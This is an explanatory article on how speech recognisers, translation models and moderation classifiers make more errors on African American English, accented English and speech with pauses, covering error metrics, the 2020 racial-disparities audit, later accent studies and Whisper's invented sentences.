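# How language models misread speech and writing from non-English-speaking and marginalised communities

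## How speech and text become data, and how errors are counted

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into written text. Companies, public bodies and researchers use it, along with machine translation and classifiers that sort posts into categories such as "hateful", to process far more speech and writing than people could go through themselves. All these systems make more mistakes, and different ones, on some language varieties than on others. A language variety is a form of a language that a group shares, such as a regional dialect, the accent of people who learned it as a second language, or African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. The systems usually make the fewest mistakes on the standard variety, which schools and newspapers use.

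Unequal error, which statisticians call differential misclassification, is an error rate that differs between the groups being compared. A researcher who works only from the output may never notice it, because a wrong transcript looks just like a correct one, though the people affected may notice when a voice assistant fails them or a post disappears.

### From a remark to a row in a table

Suppose a tenant tells an interviewer, in Spanish, *Mi casero ya no nos insulta* ("My landlord no longer insults us"). A housing charity has several hundred such interviews and wants to know how many tenants suffer abuse. Nobody has time to listen to them all, so software processes them in stages.

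A speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper turns the recording into a transcript. It is a neural network trained on many hours of speech paired with text, and it outputs words that are probable given the sound and the preceding words. A translation model such as Meta's NLLB then translates the Spanish transcript into English. *MCAT* (2025), a paper on speech translation in 70 languages, uses these two models to illustrate the usual two-step design. Next, a classifier or a suitably instructed general language model gives the English sentence a label, here "abuse" or "no abuse". Finally, a script or spreadsheet adds up the labels, which requires no model.

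If the recogniser drops the short word *no*, the transcript becomes *Mi casero ya nos insulta*, which is correct Spanish for "My landlord insults us now." The translation is faithful, and "abuse" is the right label for the English sentence. Every stage after the first works properly, but the charity's table now counts as abused a tenant who said the insults had stopped.

Only the transcript is passed on, so no later step can recover the missing word. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) make this point about translation in *Listening or Reading?* and add that emphasis and meaningful pauses are lost along with the sound. A strong language model can sometimes guess what was meant despite a mistake. In an example from Jung and Choi (2026), *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, the recogniser turns a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into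 one about "the first dynasty". The model there also has a passage about the Qing to work from, but the tenant's sentence comes with no such clue.

Some newer systems translate or answer directly from the sound, while others keep the sound available alongside the transcript. Both designs can use information that the transcript lacks, though Romero-Díaz and colleagues warn that a model given both sound and transcript may rely almost entirely on the text. Written posts don't pass through the speech recogniser, so their processing starts at translation or labelling.

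### Counting errors in a transcript

The usual measure is the word error rate. A person listens to the recording and writes down what the speaker said, software lines this reference up with the automatic transcript, and the mistakes fall into three types: a substitution (one word in place of another), a deletion (a dropped word) and an insertion (an added word). The formula is

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

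Say that the speaker's words are "the nurse told my sister to come back on Monday".

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | the | nurse | told | my | – | sister | to | come | back | on | Monday |
| Transcript | the | nurse | called | my | little | sister | to | come | back | – | Monday |
| Error | | | substituted | | added | | | | | dropped | |

Three errors in ten spoken words give an error rate of 0.3, or 30%. The number of errors is divided by the number of words spoken, so a transcript with many added words can have a rate above 100%.

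The measure is simple but rather blunt because it counts every error equally. If the recogniser drops *mi* from the tenant's sentence, it leaves "landlord no longer insults us", which anyone would understand. If it drops *no* instead, the meaning reverses. Both transcripts have one error in six words, about 17%. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, noting that transcribing "Patrick" as "Patricia" counts the same as transcribing it as "playing".

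The better transcript can have the higher word error rate. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a transcript that gets many filler words wrong but keeps its meaning with one whose only error is in a crucial name. It proposes measuring the share of utterances whose meaning changed, but an automatic method of judging meaning may work poorly on the same language varieties as the speech recogniser. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, prefer counting wrong characters to counting wrong words, and add a score for how far apart two sentences are in meaning. Word error rate is still the commonly used measure.

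It also has no separate category for invented text, meaning words that nobody said and that no sound in the recording explains. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that transcribing a stutter with too many repetitions adds words, just as making up a sentence does.

The error count depends heavily on how auditors clean the two texts before comparing them, though studies rarely highlight these choices. Auditors remove capitals and punctuation, often delete "um", and may treat "gonna" and "going to" as the same. Suppose a speaker of African American English says "he working" and the recogniser writes "he is working". In a strict count, the added "is" is an error. If auditors first convert both texts to standard grammar, they count no errors, which hides the software's change to the speaker's words.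 Mei and colleagues argue that auditors should ask speakers how they want their words to appear, and should report results under several kinds of cleaning.

The overall error rate also depends on how recordings are combined. If one recording has 5 errors in 100 words and another has 2 errors in 4 words, pooling them gives 7 errors in 104 words, or about 7%, while averaging their two rates gives 27.5%.

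*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways researchers compare error rates between groups. They either subtract one rate from the other or divide the difference by the lower rate. The two methods can give opposite answers about whether a gap is narrowing. If an upgrade cuts one group's error rate from 10% to 5% and another's from 20% to 12%, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, but it grows from 100% to 140% of the lower rate.

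### Counting errors in labels

The standard for labels comes from annotators, who mark examples as hateful or harmless. They might mark 100 posts, for instance, and a classifier might then flag some of them.

| Annotators' label | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 24, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that get a flag: 8 of 80, or 10%. It is easy to confuse the last two. Here a third of the flags are wrong, yet only a tenth of the harmless posts receive one. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, their harmonic mean:

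F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 doesn't count the 72 harmless posts that the classifier correctly left unflagged.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 88% here. A classifier that flagged nothing would still reach 80%, and Google advises developers against relying on accuracy when one class is rare. Precision also falls when hateful posts are rare. If the same classifier were given 10,000 posts, of which only 100 were hateful, it would catch 80 of those and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 67% to about 7%. Precision measured on a test set where half the posts are hateful is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary forum.

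Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. A higher threshold generally means fewer false flags but more missed hateful posts.

These figures show unequal error only when they are calculated separately for each group of writers. Suppose 60 of the 80 harmless posts are in standard English and 20 are in another variety, and that 2 of the 8 false flags are on the first group and 6 are on the second. The overall false positive rate is 10%, but the rate is about 3% for posts in standard English and 30% for posts in the other variety. The higher rate is an example of over-flagging, which means marking harmless content as harmful more often than is justified.

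The annotators may of course disagree among themselves. To see how researchers measure that, put a second annotator in the classifier's place and keep the numbers. The two people agree on 88 posts of 100, but some of that is luck. One calls 20% of posts hateful and the other 24%, and two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would agree 65.6% of the time (0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76). Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

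kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ 0.344 = 0.65

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the two annotators disagree more than chance predicts. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. For this table, alpha is also 0.65. There is no fixed threshold for a good enough score. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that researchers do not all accept the usual verbal scale, from "poor" to "almost perfect", and that scores depend on the task and on how rare each label is.

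### Two kinds of moderation tool

Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, is the best-known tool of the older kind. It gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make someone leave a discussion. The scores are based on human labels. For one large collection of comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw generally had 3 to 10 people rate each comment, so that a model could learn to predict how likely a person is to find a comment toxic. The model isn't given the written definition. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this type learns the rule indirectly, from what the flagged examples have in common.

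According to Google's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a Perspective score of 0.8 means that 8 in 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject that reading because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a data set in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. They also object that the tool scores text with no information about who is addressing whom. A reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, scores the same as identical words from an attacker. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but much of the published research on toxicity depends on it.

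The newer kind of tool is a moderation model, a language model that decides whether content breaks a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the post together and returns a decision with its reasoning. Whoever runs it can change the policy without retraining the model. It is slower and needs more computing power than a classifier, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

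Many products fall in between. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes several. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy in its prompt but returns only a probability. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation scores a fixed set of categories, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a category from a list of 14 hazards. Developers can replace the built-in list in a later version, Llama Guard 4, with their own, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) does. A model given a written policy still depends on human labels, because if the policy forbids "demeaning" language, what the model treats as demeaning still comes from its training.

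### Where unequal error comes from

Training data is the most obvious source of errors. If nearly all the recordings used to train a speech recogniser are in standard accents, it tends to transcribe a word with an unfamiliar vowel as the most similar-sounding common word. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (2026) observes that developers have built most language technology for standard forms of languages, which leaves out many other forms. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026) cites census figures of 121 languages and more than 19,000 dialects for India alone. Many whole languages are low-resource, meaning that little recorded or written material exists to train a model on.

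Filtering makes the imbalance worse. The automatic quality filters that developers run over web text before training disproportionately discard non-standard writing, according to *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a paper on an urban youth variety of Dutch. Hartmann and colleagues report that some developers have also used Perspective API to remove toxic text, so any text it wrongly flags is left out of the next model's training data. How much each stage contributes is an open question. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which compares models' behaviour on standard and non-standard English, acknowledges that its experiments cannot show where in training the differences arise.

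Labels made by outsiders are harder to detect. Suppose five annotators judge a post in a variety that only one of them speaks. If the other four mistake a joke for an insult, the majority label is "hateful", and the classifier learns to label such jokes as hateful. The test uses the same majority label as the correct answer, so a classifier that accepts the joke is marked wrong. Agreement scores don't expose the problem, because people who misunderstand a post in the same way agree with each other. People outside Jigsaw can't check for this problem in Perspective API, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. Reference transcripts carry the same risk, since a transcriber who doesn't know a dialect may write down the wrong words, and the software is then scored against them.

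Test sets also leave out some groups. Removing the 20 harmless posts in the other variety from the table above lowers the false positive rate from 10% to 3%, but the classifier treats those writers exactly as before. Jigsaw had a similar problem with Perspective API. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that the model did well on its test data and that the team had checked the annotators' labels for accuracy, but users discovered that the model was flagging harmless comments that contained identity terms.

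## Speech recognition for African American English and other accents

Research on how speech recognisers handle different accents usually starts from an audit by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Companies update these systems continually, so the figures describe older versions. Researchers still disagree about what caused the gap, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, more Black speech in the training data won't help much if the main problem was poor recordings.

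### The 2020 audit

The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which linguists had recorded in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The interviews with white speakers came from Voices of California, recorded in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two sets by speaker age, gender and snippet length. This left 2,141 snippets from each collection, 19.8 hours in total. Transcripts by human experts served as the reference.

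Every system did worse on the Black speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates overall, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. So the best system had a higher error rate for Black speakers than the worst system had for white speakers. Error rates were highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

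These averages understate the practical difference. A transcript with an error rate above 50% is of little use, and 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had error rates that high, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Speech recognisers of that period typically combined an acoustic model, which identified the speech sounds in a recording, with a language model, which estimated how likely different word sequences were. To find out which part was at fault, Koenecke and colleagues first checked vocabulary. The vocabulary of Google's system included at least 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers used and 98.6% of the white speakers' words, so missing words couldn't explain much.

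The researchers next measured how predictable the words were. They ran the human transcripts through three public language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, because the companies' own models were secret. For each model they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point, so a lower number means the words are more predictable. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers'. If anything, the Black speakers should have been easier to transcribe, partly because they had used fewer different words.

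The last test used 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and about the same age had both said. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers (13% against 7% with Microsoft's system). Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible, probably because developers had trained them on too little Black speech.

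### How much of the gap comes from the recordings

Comparing identical phrases rules out wording as the cause of the gap, but the recordings of those phrases came from the same two collections as the rest of the data. One project recorded all the Black speakers and another recorded all the white speakers, so a difference in microphones, rooms or background noise would also have produced a gap on identical phrases.

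In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) attribute speech recognisers' poor results on African American English to both dialect and recording quality. When recordings from different places differ in both, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other, a problem they call "confounding by provenance".

Koenecke and colleagues had themselves warned that region might have affected their results, since their Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and their white speakers in California. They addressed this mainly by comparing the three CORAAL sites. They took 50 snippets from each site, counted the sounds and grammatical forms typical of African American English, and divided the count by the number of words to get a "dialect density".

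| Site | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | not coded |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | not coded |

Error rates were lower at sites where people used fewer dialect features, and Rochester's rate was close to Sacramento's. These results make it hard to believe that all of CORAAL's recordings are poor, but they don't rule out recording quality as an explanation. If the Princeville recordings were noisier than the Rochester ones, the three sites would rank in the same order regardless of how people spoke. The Rochester sample is also small, with only 13 speakers.

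A better check uses speakers from one region, all recorded by the same project. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) used such recordings from Washington State in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. They chose four speakers from each of four groups: African American, white, Chicanx (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people of the region. All 16 were native English speakers and read words from a list in the frame "write ___ today". The researchers ran the recordings through 2022 versions of four commercial systems.

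| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicanx | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

A gap between Black and white speakers remains when region, recording conditions and wording are the same, but here it is 5 points, compared with 16 in the 2020 audit. Better-matched recordings, newer systems or the task itself may explain some of the difference, since dialect features are more frequent in conversation than in a word list. With four speakers per group, one unusual voice could also shift an average by several points, and IBM's system showed no Black–white gap. Dialect very probably causes errors, but "twice as many errors" describes one set of recordings and shouldn't be quoted as a constant.

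### Sounds that lead to the wrong word

Consonant cluster reduction is one of the sound patterns that researchers have studied most. A speaker drops the last consonant of a group at the end of a word, so "test" sounds like "tess" and "cold" like "coal". Speakers of many varieties of English do this, though under different conditions. The shortened word is harder to identify because more words resemble it. "Tess" is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten".

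Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured the effect in 34 hours of CORAAL interviews from Washington, DC. They transcribed the speech with wav2vec 2.0, an openly available recogniser, and used a separate program that detected from the sound whether a speaker had dropped the consonant. They did the same for words ending in "-ing", which many people pronounce "-in". The reduced pronunciations raised the word error rate by 2 to 4 percentage points.

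That is statistically significant but small. Mojarad and Tang cite other researchers' overall error rate of 52.8% for wav2vec 2.0 on CORAAL, so these two pronunciations can explain only a small part of it. Other reasons for caution are that the interviews date from 1968 and 1969, nobody checked the program's decisions by ear, and wav2vec 2.0 is an older model trained on 960 hours of speech (Whisper's first version was trained on about 680,000).

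Mojarad and Tang also tested whether context helps by adding a language model, which cut the number of wrong transcriptions of the words they were studying from 12,734 to 8,283. The share of those errors that were words one sound away from the correct one fell from 7.9% to 3.3%. Even the share without the language model is small, which again suggests that dropped consonants are a minor part of the problem. Ordinary users would probably see a smaller improvement from adding a language model, because Mojarad and Tang trained theirs on transcripts of all the Washington interviews, including the ones in the test.

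Speech recognition models can retain information about consonants that a speaker drops, as Mojarad and Tang (2026) found in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*. They fed small versions of the two models 6,760 words from CORAAL speakers in Washington and Detroit, half of them with the final consonant dropped. They then trained simple classifiers on the numbers that each model computes at each stage of processing. The classifiers could tell reduced words from full ones with high accuracy. When a speaker drops the "t" of a word ending in "nt" or the "d" of one ending in "nd", only an "n" seems to remain, but the models' internal numbers still carried information about which consonant was missing.

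So the models do encode the pattern. They may not use it to predict words, because a classifier trained to detect the pattern may find information that the model does not use. But the finding gives developers some reason to hope that better training on African American speech could reduce these errors without a new model design.

Vowels cause a different sort of confusion. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, and many African American speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. In Scott and colleagues' recordings, "caught" was transcribed as "cot" and "pin" as "pen"; "next" was also transcribed as "neck". The word list probably made such confusions more likely, because either "pin" or "pen" fits in "write ___ today".

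Scott and colleagues conclude that vowel differences drive the unequal error rates, but their counts don't support so strong a conclusion. In Apple's case, the three features they report in detail (the two vowel patterns and consonant cluster reduction) coincided with 13 of the system's 1,854 errors on African American speakers. White speakers kept "cot" and "caught" apart almost as often as African American speakers did, 4.0 times per person against 4.33. The researchers also counted errors by sound instead of by word, which cut the rates by 42% to 54% because many wrong words were near misses, such as "into da" for "in today". But that drop is for all speakers together, so it does little to explain why some groups had more errors than others. An earlier study of the Pacific Northwest, cited by Mojarad and Tang, attributed up to 20% of errors to dialect pronunciation. Rhythm, pitch and speaking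 rate are other possible causes, but they are harder to count.

### Grammar

The 2020 audit found no problem with the language models on average, but they could still do poorly on particular constructions. African American English has a habitual "be", which marks a regular action. "She be working" means she usually works, while "she working" means she is working now.

Martin and Tang tested two speech recognisers, the open DeepSpeech and Google's commercial system, on more than 100 hours of African American English (*Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2020). According to the review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), both recognised habitual "be" less reliably than other uses of "be", and Google's system did better than DeepSpeech. All the speech compared was African American English, so the gap between uses of "be" can't come from Black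 and white speakers having been recorded in different projects. This makes the result a useful complement to the audit, though it covers only one word.

Koenecke and colleagues had found limited evidence of the same pattern. They tested five phrases in which a speaker had left out a form of "be", and each was less predictable to GPT-2 than its standard equivalent. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". A recogniser that uses a language model with this bias will be biased towards writing the standard form.

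Such corrections can change a speaker's meaning. For example, transcribing "she be working" as "she'll be working" turns a statement about a habit into one about the future. The split between acoustic and language models is less clear than it was in 2020, because many newer recognisers learn both jobs in a single network.

### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Developers have since trained much larger recognisers on far more speech. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this has been enough to close the gaps, using 16 systems and eight datasets of accented English. The oldest system is a DeepSpeech release from October 2021, and the newest is Meta's Omnilingual ASR, from November 2025, which covers more than 1,600 languages. The others include OpenAI's Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary and Google's Chirp 3.

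For each dataset, the gap was the difference in error rate between the accent with the highest average error rate and a standard accent, which was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the eighth. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 percentage points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American readers of *The Little Prince*.

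Metzger and colleagues tested whether newer systems had smaller gaps by computing a rank correlation between release date and gap size, which would be −1 if the gap shrank with every release and 0 if there were no trend. The gap declined significantly in two of the eight datasets. One was the Irish comparison (−0.75), but the gap there had widened again with each of the last three releases, and the newest system was back at the historical average of 9.2 points. The other was a set of read sentences with Vietnamese-accented speakers (−0.60), where even the system that handled that accent best had a gap of 10 points. In the other six datasets, the gap went up and down with no significant trend.

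Metzger and colleagues traced this to setbacks, cases in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. They averaged the size of the setbacks over all such pairs.

| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Average setback for that accent (points) | Average setback for the standard accent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read aloud | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
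| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. Some of the later transcripts are plainly bad. For example, a speaker whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language, read out "the salt shaker is empty". Whisper's first version, from 2022, transcribed it correctly, but Canary, released in 2025 and a leader on a standard multilingual ranking, produced "the sword sheikah is empty".

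Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how recognisers are tested. Developers check a new recogniser against standard collections of speech, much as programmers run tests to make sure an update hasn't broken anything. These collections always include mainstream American English. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accent at all, and four of the ten model families had none that did. Some collections do contain a range of accents, but a developer who reports one average over the whole collection will hardly notice if a system gets much worse for a small group, such as Nkore speakers.

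This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of setbacks, but Metzger and colleagues did not test it directly. They don't show that systems had smaller gaps when their developers checked more accents.

The size of the gaps also needs careful reading, because each figure compares the standard accent with the worst-served one and doesn't measure the gap for a typical accent. Picking the worst-served accent exaggerates the gap when the groups are small. The ALLSTAR collection has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five for each, so the accent with the highest error rate in any one test will rank worst partly by chance. The worst-served accent changes from Vietnamese to Cantonese to Nkore depending on what the ALLSTAR speakers were reading.

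Four of the eight datasets come from that one collection of university students, so the datasets are not fully independent. For the spontaneous L2-Arctic recordings, the American standard is a single recording that one of the researchers made. With only 16 systems, a correlation must reach about −0.5 to be significant, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

The largest setback, 65 points for Nkore speakers, is the difference between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, a model built to cover more than a thousand languages. Meta acknowledged in its report that Whisper beat MMS on some standard tests. The setback did not come from an update to an existing product, but it shows what can happen to some users if a company switches to a newer model from another developer and checks only the headline score.

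Apart from the British and Irish recordings, the non-standard accents belong to people who learned English as a second language. None of the collections has a category for African American English, so the results can't show whether the gap Koenecke and colleagues found has narrowed, though they make it unwise to assume it has.

Targeted training can reduce recognition errors on African American English. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a program that recognises dialect from sound to select African American English recordings, then training an existing recogniser further on them. The recogniser's error rate on African American English fell by a relative 7.7%, and the relative gap to mainstream English fell by 38.9%. Metzger and colleagues point out that the makers of future models are not obliged to adopt such methods.

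### Being misheard

Companies use automatic transcripts to score job applicants' recorded answers, schools use them in oral reading tests, and doctors use them to write up visits, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). A transcription error in any of these settings can count against the speaker, who may never see the transcript.

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used software to transcribe tutors' speech and then classify how well they were teaching. Black tutors' talk was of higher quality than white tutors' when judged from human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared with machine transcripts. The speech recogniser made more errors on Black tutors' speech, which led the classifiers to misjudge what they had said. Further training on Black speech reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

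People also notice and react to being misheard. Mengesha and colleagues titled their study of how recognition errors affect African Americans "I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive". Scott and colleagues, summarising other research, write that users often feel "othered" by technology that fails to recognise their speech. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* notes that some may slow down or change their pronunciation to suit the machine. If they do, recordings of people talking to voice assistants will make the software look better than it is, because the speakers have already adapted to it.

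Such accounts are a small part of the literature. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, searched for research on fairness in speech recognition for African American English and similar varieties. Of the 44 papers that met their criteria, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from human-computer interaction, and 2 from linguistics. They argue that speakers should have a say in how developers collect, label and test speech data, because people who don't know the variety can introduce errors at each step. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) calls for evaluations of speech recognition to focus on users' experience and the emotional impact of errors, which word error rate doesn't measure.

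### Models that answer speech directly

Newer models can process speech and reply without transcribing it first. This removes the step at which Ezema and colleagues' tutors lost their advantage, but the accent is now part of the model's input and could affect its replies in other ways.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares the answers that three such models gave to speakers with six English accents. Another language model judged the answers. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to southern British speakers and its least helpful to Eastern European ones, a gap of 0.59 points on the judge's scale. For Qwen3-Omni, whose answers were the best overall, the gap between accents was only 0.14. The models were about equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the judge's comparisons for respectfulness were ties. The tone of a less helpful answer would therefore have done little to alert the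 speaker.

In the same paper's second method, the judge picked the best and worst answers from a set, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. Scores for single answers may detect small differences that a forced choice misses, or the differences may be specific to one model.

Accent has even less effect on questions with fixed answers. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model's accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions in English was between 78.75% and 80.5% for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options mattered more than accent, lowering accuracy by 5.25 points for the British woman's voice and by 1 to 1.5 points for the Indian voices. This kind of test can't show whether a model gives some speakers less helpful advice, since the model only has to choose the right option. The results do suggest that the model understood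 the questions about equally well in these three accents.

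## Sentences that Whisper invents

OpenAI's Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that sound like nothing in the recording. Researchers call this hallucination. It differs from the errors that speech recognisers make with accents, where the wrong word usually sounds like the right one, as "pen" sounds like "pin". Hallucination is rare in clear, continuous speech and much more common when a recording contains silence, noise or long pauses.

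Whisper was released in 2022 and is still very widely used, partly because it covers 99 languages. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

### How a recogniser comes to write over silence

Whisper has an encoder, which turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a series of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the decoder gives every possible next token a probability, based on the sound and the text so far, and the software normally picks the most probable one. The decoder is therefore a language model that also takes sound as input.

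While somebody is talking, the sound determines most of Whisper's word choices. The hum of an air conditioner doesn't favour any particular word, so Whisper's output depends on what people usually write instead. If the first token happens to be "Thank", the next is very likely to be "you", whatever the microphone picked up, and "for watching" is a common way to continue. Within a few tokens, Whisper gives high probability to a sentence that began as a weak guess.

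Whisper should end the transcript at once when the audio is silent, but its training gave it few good examples of this. OpenAI trained the model on internet audio with text that nobody had checked by hand. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain that some stretches of silence, noise or music may have come with unrelated text, which would have taught the model to write fluently over them. A caption thanking viewers over a video's closing music would have this effect.

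As a safeguard, Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. The software discards the text only if that estimate is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1 (a typical probability of less than 37% per token). Invented sentences often meet neither condition, because fluent text is made of probable tokens and the no-speech estimate can be low even when nobody is speaking.

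A person with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may search for a word for several seconds, leaving near-silence in an otherwise ordinary recording. The pause may also leave a half-finished sentence, which a language model can easily complete.

### Counting the inventions

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large count from outside OpenAI of sentences that Whisper invents. It uses 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people with aphasia and a control group. The speakers talk about their lives or retell stories such as Cinderella.

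Whisper often invents something different each time, so the researchers looked for inventions by transcribing every clip twice, in April and May 2023. They picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the person had spoken. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers checked the selected clips by hand and confirmed inventions in 187, or 1.4% of all clips. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times.

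The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful in content, because the additions were violent or sexual, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a website. In one clip, a speaker described a girl asking her dad to fetch a cat from a tree, and Whisper added, "The others sat next to her and fondled her." Another transcript of the same sentence added "That's my daughter", which also counted as harmful because it made up a relationship. The 38% therefore includes inventions of widely varying severity, and it doesn't measure whether anyone was harmed as a result.

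Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained between speakers of similar age, gender, race and education. Pauses are the obvious explanation, since clips from speakers with aphasia contained no voice for 41% of their length on average, against 15% for the control group.

Pauses seem to be one of several causes of inventions, and the evidence for their role is weaker than those two figures suggest. Within the aphasia group, clips with inventions were 42.4% silent and the rest 40.6%. In the control group, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. In the study's statistical model, going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, while ten more spoken words raise them by about 75%.

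Mei and colleagues, the same team of five, used AphasiaBank again in October 2023 to test six services on longer recordings, each containing everything a speaker said in one turn. Across 6,185 files, every service had a word error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. Rev AI did best, with 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%.

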